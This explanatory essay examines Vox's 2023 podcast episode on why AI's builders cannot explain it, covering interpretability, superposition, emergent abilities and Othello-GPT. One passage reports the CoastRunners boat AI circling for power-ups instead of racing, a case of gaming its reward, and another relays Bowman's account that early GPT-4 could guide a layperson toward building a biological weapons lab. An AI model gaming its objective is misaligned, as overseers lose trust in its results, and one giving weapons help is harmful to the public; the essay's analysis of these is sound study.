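# "The Black Box": the 2023 Unexplainable episode on why AI's creators cannot explain it

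## What does the episode say, and who made it?

"The Black Box: Even AI's creators don't understand it" is an episode of *Unexplainable*, Vox's podcast about open questions in science. Vox, an American news site, released it on 12 July 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT came out. The episode claims that the people who build modern AI systems cannot explain precisely how those systems work or how the technology might evolve. It runs 35 minutes and is the first of two parts.

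A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training sets the weights automatically. A computer runs examples through the network again and again, changing the weights a little each time so that the outputs score better. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT runs on one. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings are obscure. Interpretability is research that tries to work out what a trained network computes inside.

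Noam Hassenfeld reported and produced the episode and wrote its music. Brian Resnick and Katherine Wells edited it, with help from Meradith Hoddinott and Byrd Pinkerton, who belongs to the show's regular team. Serena Solin, Tien Nguyen and Mandy Nguyen checked the facts, and Cristian Ayala mixed the episode and designed its sound. These credits accompany a shorter, 26-minute rerun, Hassenfeld's *We don’t know how AI works…* (2023), which Vox released on 1 September on its news podcast *Today, Explained*.

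The original title states the claim most bluntly. In the two descriptions, Vox wrote that researchers can't explain AI "precisely" and don't understand "exactly" how it does what it does. A week later, Hassenfeld summed up the episode by saying that even experts "often" don't understand these systems. A partial explanation of a language model would refute the title but not these hedged versions.

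### The speakers and their argument

The fullest record of the argument is an interview with Sam Bowman, who in 2023 was both a professor at New York University and a researcher at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Hassenfeld (2023) published the interview as a companion article, *Even the scientists who build AI can’t tell you how it works*, and told readers that it was part of the series. Bowman does not speak in the second part, so he must appear in the first. Vox edited the printed version for length and clarity, so its wording may differ from what listeners heard. Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter, speaks in both parts.

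Bowman had recently written a paper on what nobody knows about systems like ChatGPT. Hassenfeld does not name the paper, but it is most likely "Eight Things to Know About Large Language Models", which had led to Bowman's appearance a month earlier on another podcast, Pushkin's *The Mystery at the Heart of ChatGPT* (2023).

When asked for the biggest unknown, Bowman gave two. The first is that researchers cannot look inside a language model and identify the concepts it uses, the rules it reasons by, or what it does and doesn't know, with only "the tiniest" exceptions. The second is that developers cannot reliably steer these systems. They can nudge a model towards what they want, but they find out whether the nudge worked by releasing the model and watching. Bowman said the two unknowns are connected. If engineers could read a model's rules, they could check a correction before anyone used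 the product instead of relying on trial and error.

Bowman contrasted neural networks with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s. Deep Blue was an ordinary program, and a programmer could say in a few sentences what any bit of its code was for, such as looking seven moves ahead. Bowman said that one can report only that a neural network has a lot of little numbers that go up and down and together do something involving language. His complaint is narrower than the phrase "black box" suggests, because researchers can read all the numbers but lack a short account of them in terms a person can use.

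The first part also covers AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the best human players at the board game Go. In the second part, Vox's *The Black Box: In AI we trust?* (2023), Hassenfeld refers back to it twice, once as an achievement and once as a case of people following a machine's advice even when it looks wrong. Piper adds that such a program sometimes finds a brilliant move that no Go master would have thought of. Such a move is valuable because no human would have found it, but that also makes it hard for a human to vet.

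### The analogies

Bowman explained most of this to Hassenfeld through comparisons, and much of the argument depends on them. The simplest comparison is to autocomplete. A developer feeds the model text from the web, has it guess each next word, and corrects it using the actual next word. Months of this produce what Bowman called a really fancy autocomplete tool. Test users then vote its answers up or down, and further training makes the popular kind more likely. The comparison shows that developers supply the text and the scoring but never write down how to answer a question.

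Hassenfeld then asked how anyone can fail to understand something they built. Bowman answered that the developers hadn't really built it. He compared the work to growing a decorative hedge, where the gardener plants a seed and clips the plant towards a chosen shape without needing to know its biology. The clipping stands for the late corrections that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard used a tomato plant to make the same point in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025). The hedge comparison makes the developers' position look better than it is, because people have clipped hedges for centuries and can predict fairly well how one will grow, even without the biology, while language models had no such record.

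Hassenfeld illustrates that gap with another image, the mystery box, taken from Bowman's paper. A small language model picks up the statistics of text, for instance that "the" tends to come before a noun. Larger ones learn to rhyme, program and write a passable school essay. Bowman said that nobody designed those abilities in; the developers run the same code for longer, on more computers, with more data. A laboratory that puts tens or hundreds of millions of dollars into a new model can reasonably guess that it will do more than the last one, but can't predict what the new abilities will be. Bowman concluded that AI companies can't really have product roadmaps. As a more worrying example, he said that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could at first do a decent job of guiding a layperson through building a biological weapons lab. By his account, OpenAI had not intended this and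 then spent months getting rid of the behaviour.

Bowman ended by comparing interpretability to biology as the study of organisms, or neuroscience as the study of human minds. The comparison is rough, but he said interpretability is hard for the same reason cognitive science is: nobody can work out a person's reasoning by watching their neurons fire. Networks might be harder still, since people at least have some intuition about how other people think. A large model also has hundreds of billions of connections, and Bowman reckoned that even if a few hours of study could explain one piece, explaining the whole model would take every person on Earth. That is not much of an exaggeration, since dividing 400 billion connections among about eight billion people would give each person fifty, though it assumes that people do the work themselves. The brain comparison also leaves out that a researcher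 can record every unit in a network, change any weight and run the same input again, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain.

Bowman distinguished two kinds of interpretability research. Some researchers take a finished system such as ChatGPT and try to map its numbers onto meanings. Others try to build systems in which every piece has an understandable meaning from the start. He said both had turned out to be extremely hard, and he did not think either was progressing fast enough.

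### Opacity as an open question

Vox closed its description of the episode by asking whether researchers will "ever understand" AI. The question fits the show, which in the preceding weeks had covered whether animals grieve, why people dream and what the undeciphered symbols of the Indus civilization mean. Alongside those subjects, the inside of a language model looks like another natural mystery that scientists found and have yet to explain. Vox treated AI similarly in a January 2025 episode titled "Will AI ever ... feel?".

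Some people disagreed that AI's opacity was a natural mystery for which nobody was to blame. Axios' *AI's scariest mystery* (2023), published the same month, made much the same claim as the episode but included a reply from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. He had written that the "blackboxness" of neural networks was "vastly exaggerated". In his view, researchers had fantastic tools for analyzing networks, and the obstacles were cultural and political. Building things has more prestige than understanding them, he argued, and the money goes to companies. Other critics said that AI companies use "we don't know how it works" to avoid accountability.

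Bowman worked for such a company, so the suspicion applies to him, but what he said does not fit it very well. He described a quickly improving technology with no meaningful regulation, which nobody had good ideas about how to control. That is an odd thing to volunteer if the aim is to be left alone. Narayanan's objection is more serious because it can be tested. If neglect is the main obstacle, more money and more people should make the networks explainable fairly quickly. If Bowman was right about the difficulty, researchers would still be held back by the size of the networks and the lack of concepts to describe them. In the second part, Sigal Samuel, who writes about AI and ethics for Vox, raises a gloomier possibility, though she does not argue it through. She suggests that a system much more powerful than a human brain may be hard to interpret almost by its nature, since the complexity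 that makes it useful also makes it opaque.

### The second part

In the sequel, which came out on 19 July 2023 and lasts about 31 minutes, Hassenfeld turns from the problem of not understanding AI to the problem of relying on it. He begins with an AI that OpenAI had set to teach itself a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, with a high score as the goal. Dario Amodei, who ran the experiment and later became chief executive of Anthropic, came back to find the boat circling in a lagoon, on fire, hitting the same power-ups each time they reappeared. The game gave points for power-ups and none for finishing first. Hassenfeld then describes a hiring tool that Amazon trained on ten years of résumés and that learned to mark down those containing the word "women's"; Amazon tested it but never used it. Piper explains that companies and armies will still hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper than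 staff and nobody wants to be slower than a rival that has it. She worries that early successes will teach people to follow its advice without checking it. Samuel wants development or deployment to slow down, and she points to draft European rules that would require companies to show that high-risk products are safe.

In Vox's account, Hassenfeld concedes near the start of this part that technology does not require understanding, and that engineers don't always know exactly how their inventions work when they first design them. He gives no example, but steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory behind them. Hassenfeld says AI is different because researchers often can't predict what they will get, and can't steer it well either.

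This is a fair answer, but it changes what the argument rests on. An opaque machine that behaved predictably would be no worse than an early steam engine, so the danger must come from unexpected behaviour. Once Amodei looked at how the game awarded points, he could explain the boat's behaviour completely without reading the system's weights. The boat is therefore good evidence that AI systems find solutions their designers didn't foresee, but not that their inner workings can't be explained. Piper comes closer to connecting opacity with surprise when she says that people can't ask such an untransparent system what the risks of its plan are. If she is right, opacity matters because it removes a check that might have caught the surprise beforehand.

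## Why can engineers build a neural network and still not explain it?

IBM's engineers could have run the check Piper has in mind on Deep Blue, because people had written down nearly everything the machine knew about chess. DeepMind's engineers could run only part of it on AlphaGo, and OpenAI's can hardly run it on ChatGPT. The difference depends on whether a program's knowledge is in code that a person wrote or in weights set during training. It isn't due to carelessness, since people designed all three programs in detail.

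### Where the knowledge sits

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, in a six-game match in 1997. Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built it with Murray Campbell, credited, among other things, a chess search engine on a single chip, many processors working in parallel, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. The search tried out sequences of moves, examining up to about 200 million positions a second. The evaluation function scored the positions those sequences led to, so that the program could compare them. People designed most of that function, trying to include every consideration they could find in chess books and then adding terms to cover the known weaknesses of computer players. An engineer could find out why Deep Blue scored one position higher than another by checking which terms had made the difference.

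None of this let Deep Blue's designers foresee its moves. Nobody can look through 200 million positions in a second, and if the designers could have predicted its play, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. So a machine's makers may be able to explain how it works even when they can't predict what it will do.

People had never managed to write a good evaluation function for Go, because the value of a position is so hard to put into rules. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a program that uses neural networks instead. A policy network proposes moves, and a value network estimates who is winning. DeepMind trained them on games between human experts and then on games that the program played against itself. A search written by people uses the networks' outputs to look ahead, so AlphaGo combines a readable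 search with judgement that nobody wrote. Much of the program's strength came from the networks, which played about as well as the best earlier Go programs even with the search switched off.

The best-known example of that judgement is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016. AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a familiar way of pressing on an opponent's stone, but farther from the edge than players normally do. A professional commentator put the stone on his demonstration board, then moved it because he thought it was a mistake. Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply.

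A log of AlphaGo's search would reveal little about why it played there. The position held no decisive tactics, and a strong player could see the likely continuations. The hard part was judging whether the resulting shapes would be valuable fifty or a hundred moves later, and AlphaGo's version of that judgement was in its weights. KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, gives the move about a quarter of its preference before it searches.

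Move 37 mattered less to the game than its fame suggests. According to KataGo's analysis, it barely changed the chances of winning, other moves were about as good, and Lee answered it well. Human professionals also choose moves by a feel for the position that they struggle to put into words. Move 37 is good evidence that a program's judgement can be stored in weights where no one can look it up, but it gives little reason to think people could never understand that judgement. Grandmasters have since learned chess ideas that researchers extracted from AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero.

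ChatGPT has no hand-written search of this kind, and there is no rule for deciding who won a conversation. After the next-word training, OpenAI had people write sample answers and rank the model's attempts. It trained a second network to predict their rankings, then adjusted the language model to produce answers that the second network scored highly. AlphaGo's standard of success was a rule anyone could read, whereas ChatGPT's standard for a good answer is itself partly a set of trained weights. Those weights were derived from people's preferences between answers, and the training used no record of their reasons.

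The scale is also different. GPT-3, the 2020 model from which the first ChatGPT descended, has 175 billion weights arranged in 96 layers, according to Lee and Trott's *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*.

### One training step

A small example shows how knowledge gets into the weights without anyone writing it there. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of only three words, "floor", "mat" and "moon", has to continue "The cat sat on the". It gives the words scores of 1, 0 and 0, but the next word in the training text is "mat".

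The computer first turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

p(floor) = 2.718 / (2.718 + 1 + 1) = 0.576

p(mat) = p(moon) = 1 / 4.718 = 0.212

It then calculates a loss, which measures how badly the model did. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true word, here −ln 0.212 = 1.55. If the model had given "mat" a probability of 1, the loss would have been zero.

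The computer then calculates the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each score went up. For this loss, the gradient for each word is its probability, minus 1 if it is the true word. That gives (0.576, −0.788, 0.212). Moving the scores the opposite way lowers the loss. If the computer could change the scores directly, a step of size 1 would make them 0.424, 0.788 and −0.212. The probability of "mat" would rise to 0.485, and the loss would drop to 0.72.

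A real network computes the scores from its weights instead of storing them, so the computer has to pass the correction back through the layers and work out each weight's share of it. If a unit in the last layer has an output of 0.5 and one weight connects it to the score for "mat", raising that weight by some amount raises the score by half as much, so the gradient for the weight is 0.5 × −0.788 = −0.394. With a realistically small step size of 0.001, the weight goes up by 0.000394. The computer makes a similar adjustment to every other weight and moves on to more text, which may well push the same weight back down.

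No step in training records why a word was right. "Mat" might have been right because it rhymes with "cat", because it is something you can sit on, or because the sentence is a stock example in reading primers. The calculation would be the same in each case, and it strengthens whatever happened to help. A laboratory could log every adjustment to a weight since the start of training and still not know what the weight is for.

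Bowman says that someone who opens up ChatGPT just sees "millions of numbers flipping around". The numbers that change while a model answers a question are its activations, the outputs of its units, which the computer calculates afresh for each piece of text. The weights were already fixed in training. By Lee and Trott's figures, each of GPT-3's 96 layers has 49,152 units in its largest part, which makes about 4.7 million activations for a single word, so "millions" is about right as a literal count. An engineer with access to the model can save all of these activations to a file, but the file won't explain what they mean.

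### Reading the units one at a time

An obvious way to start on the file is to pick one unit, collect the passages that activate it most, and look for what they have in common. Sometimes this works. Lee and Trott describe how researchers at Tel Aviv University found a unit in a version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, that responded to military phrases ending in "base" or "bases". But often the passages have nothing obvious in common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, bits of programming language and proper names. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic.

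*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual account of how this happens. It treats a network as storing features, patterns that each stand for something, such as "this text is in French". A feature can be a direction, meaning a particular mixture of activity across several units, instead of having a unit to itself. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units by letting these directions overlap.

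An example with three features and two units shows the problem. Suppose French text sets the two units to (1, 0), a mention of dogs sets them to (−0.5, 0.87), and a date sets them to (−0.5, −0.87). Plotted as arrows, these have equal length and are spread evenly around a circle. The first unit responds to all three features, so a researcher who sees only its value of −0.5 cannot tell whether the text mentions dogs or contains a date. The second unit distinguishes dogs from dates but stays at zero for French.

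The next layer of the network can still recover the features. It measures how far the pair of activations points along each of the three directions by multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. For a French text with no dogs or dates, the results are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Many networks then set negative numbers to zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. The method is less accurate when features occur together. A French text about dogs gives (0.5, 0.87), and the same procedure recovers both features at half strength. If the text also contains a date, the three directions add up to (0, 0), and the network cannot distinguish it from a text with none of the three features.

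Superposition therefore helps only when features are rare. If each of the three features appears independently in one text in a hundred, two or more appear together in only about three texts in ten thousand. Most things people write about are rare in this sense, since very few sentences mention any given city.

Elhage and colleagues observed this tradeoff in small networks. They gave a network five features of differing importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Larger networks have much more room for this, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of units.

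Other researchers had guessed at superposition, and mathematicians had long studied the related problem of recovering a signal from too few measurements. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) added a demonstration in networks small enough to check. It also warned that it was "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a later survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), shows that a unit can respond to several features without any crowding, so a polysemantic unit is not proof of superposition. For example, two features stored in two units as (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) are at right angles and do not interfere, yet both units respond to both features. How well features can be recovered also depends on the readout method. The survey shows that when two rare features share a single dimension, a readout that sets negative numbers to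 zero can recover both almost perfectly, while any purely linear readout misses at least half of the variation in each.

In either arrangement, researchers can't understand the network by examining one unit at a time. The example above was easy because the three directions were given. In a trained language model, nobody knows in advance what the directions are or how many there are, so researchers have had to develop methods for finding them.

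### The objection that nothing is hidden

Some people deny that there is a black box. Mises Wire, the online magazine of the free-market Mises Institute, published one of the more thorough versions of this argument in *Can We Understand AI?*. The essay responds to a podcast in which the psychologist Jordan Peterson and his guest Brian Roemmele called AI systems incomprehensible. It argues that anyone can open a model and see exactly which numbers the computer multiplies and adds. Every step is defined, and even the random choices come from a distribution that somebody specified. The essay also corrects Roemmele on "hidden layers", which are the layers between input and output. All of this is true. The essay sets aside the fact that OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's weights, which is reasonable because publishing them would end the secrecy without explaining what the weights mean.

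Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, took a different view. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, told a United States Senate forum on 6 December 2023 that recent advances "have now solved this problem", but he did not name them (Casado, 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*). He was defending open-source AI by arguing that when code is published, many people can inspect it and find its flaws. The black box complicates that defence because outsiders can test a published model and experiment on it, but they can't read through billions of weights for mistakes as they would read a program.

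The firm had made the same claim a month earlier in an open letter to President Biden. *Lies and deception* (2024), an article co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely, reports that Casado later retracted the claim but kept it pinned to the top of his Twitter timeline. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also reports that he acknowledged, when pressed, that it was untrue. Both accounts come from opponents of the firm's position, and neither quotes him. If Anyone Builds It does quote the programmer John Carmack, who had signed on to the claim, as calling it "clearly incorrect" and saying that he hadn't proofread it.

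Casado made a better argument in *AI Safety Regulations*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, than the one he gave the Senate. He said that language models work by a kind of averaging over their training text, and that a published analysis shows that they use a prompt in a way that matches Bayesian learning, a standard way of updating probabilities based on evidence. "We can map them to formal systems", he said, "and we know how they work."

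Whether that is true depends on which of four things you mean. The architecture is the plan of layers and connections, and engineers wrote it. They also wrote the training procedure, which the cat-on-the-mat example shows in miniature. The arithmetic of one output is the series of multiplications and additions that turned a particular question into a particular answer, and a computer can print it. The learned method is whatever the trained weights do that makes the answers good. Mises Wire is right about the first three, but Bowman's claim is about the learned method.

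With random weights, GPT-3's architecture would produce gibberish, even though every formula would be the same and engineers could still inspect every number. So the formulas cannot explain why the trained version writes well. Casado's averaging explanation has the same gap, because an average over similar passages depends on what counts as similar, and that is what the model has learned.

Even an engineer who knows everything about how a network was made may have to look inside it to find out how it works. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Casado, mentioned experiments on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which nine plus five makes two. Networks that learn this task can use different algorithms that all give correct answers, depending on the random numbers they start from.

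*If Anyone Builds It* illustrates this with a car's differential, the gears that let two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Someone who asks how it works wants to hear about the gears, and a description in terms of quantum fields would be accurate but useless. A list of the multiplications in a language model is accurate but useless in the same way.

Lee and Trott describe an explanation of a model's inner workings that a person can follow without doing the arithmetic. In 2022 a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, studied why GPT-2 predicts "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The team traced much of this prediction to nine attention heads, components that move information between words. Two of them mark "John" as a repeated name, four use the mark to stop the model from copying "John", and three copy the remaining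 name, "Mary".

Mises Wire also complains, with better reason, that nobody has defined "interpretability" rigorously. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and did not commit to any. But the essay's own alternative is worse. It argues that because a model is a tool for understanding data, the most accurate models are the most understandable. It offers the physicist Niels Bohr's model of the atom as a comparison, but that model helped people understand atoms because they could hold it in their heads and reason with it, which nobody can do with 175 billion weights. A workable test of an explanation is whether it lets a person predict, without running the network, how the network will respond to a new input or to a change in one of its parts. By that test, the Redwood team's 25-page paper partly explained how GPT-2, a model from 2019, makes one kind of prediction. It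 did not explain how GPT-2 predicts a name rather than another kind of word.

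## Did GPT-4's unexpected abilities show that it understands?

The Redwood team set out to explain an ability that GPT-2 was already known to have. According to Hassenfeld's recap in Vox's sequel, the episode also covered what such systems "might be able to do". A summary of the episode describes a discussion of whether GPT-4 has a basic grasp of physics, an idea that some people call "silly". The example was most likely a stacking puzzle from "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a March 2023 paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, since no other physics question about GPT-4 was as well known that summer.

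### The stacking puzzle

Microsoft's researchers had access to GPT-4 before its release. They asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4 proposed laying the book flat, arranging the eggs on it in three rows of three, resting the laptop on the eggs and standing the bottle on the laptop. The nail would go on the bottle cap, point upwards. The older model behind ChatGPT had suggested putting the eggs on top of the nail.

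According to a New York Times report, the researchers had been almost sure that GPT-4 would fail, because the puzzle was original and seemed to need an intuitive understanding of the physical world. One reader relayed the report to a discussion group under a title that misidentified the researchers as GPT-4's creators. OpenAI made GPT-4, and the researchers were a Microsoft team testing it without being able to search its full training text.

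This makes the answer hard to interpret. The exact list of objects was probably new, but the ideas in the answer were not. Science teachers pile books on eggs to show how much weight the shells can bear, and plenty of people have written about it. On Scientific American's podcast, Sophie Bushwick raised the same objection to another demonstration from "Sparks", in which GPT-4 wrote code to draw a unicorn. Her guest, George Musser, was impressed that the model had combined its knowledge of unicorns with a graphics language it had learned separately, but he granted that one can always find some connection between an answer and the training data. In a different episode, Bushwick accepted that GPT-4 had unexpected abilities but still saw "no mind behind it, just the illusion of one".

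The stacking puzzle is also a single question, and the researchers chose which answers to print. Outsiders couldn't repeat the test on the same early version. A better experiment would use hundreds of puzzles and vary them to change the physics, for example by replacing the nine eggs with one or the book with a beach ball. If GPT-4 still recommended the same tower, its success with the nine eggs would look like luck.

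### What Bowman thought was predictable

*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) set out the evidence for his mystery box comparison. In his slides from the same year, *A few technical points to keep in mind*, Bowman contrasted the "shockingly predictable trends" that language models follow with developments that are "deeply unpredictable".

Developers can predict the loss from the cat-on-the-mat example, averaged over text the model has not seen. It falls along a regular curve, called a scaling law, as they add data, weights and computation. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss by extending a curve from small models that together used about a thousandth of its resources. Ganguli and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that such forecasts make it less risky to invest in large models. Scaling up can greatly improve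 a model even when its design hardly changes. OpenAI's first GPT could label short texts but generally couldn't write coherent ones, while GPT-3, with a very similar design and about 20,000 times the computation, was useful for a wide range of language tasks.

However, a model's average loss over all text is a poor guide to any one skill. Suppose one word in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from failing at sums to answering them perfectly, so that its loss on those words drops from 5 to 0. Its average loss drops by only 0.00005. Bowman pointed to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Larger models improved gradually on some tasks and abruptly on others, while on the rest their scores stayed level, fell or fluctuated. Professional forecasters also underestimated the models' progress. In a contest in summer 2021, with expert help and cash prizes, they predicted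 how language models would score on two tests over the next four years. A year later, the models had already passed the consensus forecast for 2024.

Bowman's best example, from his June 2023 interview with Pushkin, is an ability that people found in GPT-3 without building a larger model or changing its weights. When OpenAI released GPT-3, it was bad at sums such as 125 plus 467. Months later, people found that if they added "let's think step by step" to the question, the model would write out the addition column by column and very often get it right. The people who trained GPT-3 didn't know it could do this when they released it, so a failed test may show only that the testers asked in the wrong way.

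### Are the jumps real?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition until it reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. On another test, which involves judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion weights. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the network's design or training was the cause. Google then beat chance with PaLM, which had much the same design but 540 billion weights.

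A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts only when all of them are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. Steady progress on the digits then looks like this:

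| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The all-or-nothing score climbs slowly and then fast, while the number of wrong digits falls by the same amount each time. Two other things make the rise look more sudden. A model that gets each digit right one time in five will get a five-digit answer entirely right about once in 3,000 attempts, so it will probably score zero on a test of a few hundred sums. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested also included none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights, so a gradual rise over that range would appear as a single step.

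They checked this on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits, the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. When they kept the strict scoring but generated more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench appeared under just two measures, exact matching and multiple choice. Multiple choice also has a threshold. If a model raises the probability it gives the correct one of two options from 0.49 to 0.51, its mark goes from 0 to 1.

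Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They reported that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved while the scores stayed flat, and they warned that scoring only exact matches could hide gradual progress. But they called the scoring "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occur on tasks where the answer is a single choice instead of several digits that must all be correct.

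Later evidence supports them on that point. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models at successive stages of training on two large sets of exam questions. Even on measures without a threshold, such as the probability that a model gave to the right choice, performance rose sharply only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models too, at the same moment on several continuous measures. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), questions whether giving partial credit by counting wrong digits suits arithmetic at all. If the right answer is 378, both 978 and 379 have one wrong digit, but 379 is much closer.

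Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a score can rise suddenly without a sudden change in the network, and that a finer measure can sometimes give developers early warning. But they did not show how to predict which abilities a new model will have, as Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). In the same article, Jason Wei argued that for arithmetic the right answer is all that matters. The same applies to code, since one wrong line can stop a program from running. Bowman's idea of a mystery box therefore still holds, but the criticism weakens the stronger claim that abilities appear from nowhere. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

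### What would count as understanding?

Even a real jump in ability would not settle whether the model understands anything. The question was still disputed in 2025, when Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* discussed it with the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick. Some senses of "understand", such as having a conscious experience of getting the point, can't be tested by examining a model's answers. But researchers can test whether a network keeps a record of the situation it is dealing with, whether its answers depend on that record, and whether the record helps it answer new questions.

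Bowman thought that language models did some of this. He told Pushkin that calling them next-word predictors is mostly right, but a lot like calling humans chemical reactions. When a model reads a story about people walking around a house, researchers can find a rough map of the house in its activations. If they reverse the number that represents Susan being in the living room, the model continues the story as though she were somewhere else. Bowman added that the internal picture is often a mess when the material is hard or subtle.

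The clearest evidence comes from the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to the other color. In "Emergent World Representations" (2023), Kenneth Li, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the names of the squares played, in order, without the board or the rules. Yet the model's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memorization can't explain this, because when the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, the model's error rate on those games was still only 0.02%.

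The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to identify from Othello-GPT's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. It was wrong on 1.7% of squares. A probe trained on a network with random weights was wrong on about 26%, so the first probe was not just working out the board by itself. The researchers then altered Othello-GPT's activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed color or disappeared. Othello-GPT's predictions changed to fit the altered board, with an average of about 0.1 errors per position, compared with 2.7 when the activations were left alone. This also worked for boards that no legal game can produce. Othello-GPT therefore has a record of the board and uses it to choose moves.

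Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025), in "What Has a Foundation Model Found?", tested whether such a record carries over to new questions. They trained a network of about 109 million weights on the paths of planets in ten million simulated solar systems that followed Newton's law of gravity. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it a little further to give the force on a planet, which anyone who knows the law can calculate from the masses and the distance, but it did this badly. The researchers also searched for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's formula is the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance, but they found a different, meaningless formula for each sample of solar systems, including one with a sine inside another sine.

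The network didn't need forces to predict positions, so its failure doesn't prove that it contained nothing like gravity. A little extra training may also be a poor way to find out what a network has learned. But Vafa and colleagues also gave language models, including OpenAI's o3, the masses, positions and a few of the forces. Although these models had certainly been trained on text about Newton, they didn't recover the law of gravity from the numbers either.

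The same paper helps reconcile the orbit and Othello results. When the researchers trained an Othello model to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This fits next-move training, which penalizes a mistake about a disc only if it affects the next move. Othello-GPT does represent the board, but its representation may be no better than its task requires. GPT-4's egg tower could likewise have come from a usable sense of weight and support or from something much patchier, and one sensible answer isn't enough to tell which.

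Hundreds of varied puzzles would measure GPT-4's ability much better, but even a perfect score would not show how the model reached its answers. Its engineers might still not know what it represents about balance or weight. Researchers know much more about the inner workings of Othello-GPT, which can only suggest legal moves in a board game.

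## How much of the black box have researchers opened since 2023?

Othello-GPT was unusually easy to examine because researchers knew what to look for. With a language model, researchers first have to find out which features it has, and for several years their favorite method was the sparse autoencoder.

### Splitting the activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues describe its task as finding sparse, linear reconstructions, which means rewriting each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large stock.

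The first half of the network takes the activations at one point in the model and calculates a strength for each feature. There are usually far more features than the model has units at that point, but most of the strengths are zero. The second half multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activations. Training adjusts both halves to reduce both the difference between the rebuilt activations and the originals and the total strength of the features.

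The three overlapping features from the earlier example show why the second penalty matters. French text set two units to (1, 0), dogs set them to (−0.5, 0.87) and dates set them to (−0.5, −0.87). These three arrows add up to zero, so an autoencoder could rebuild the French text's (1, 0) from French at strength 1, or from French at strength 2 plus dogs and dates at strength 1 each. Both versions are exact, but the first has a total strength of 1 and the second has 4, so training favors the first, which is also the true description.

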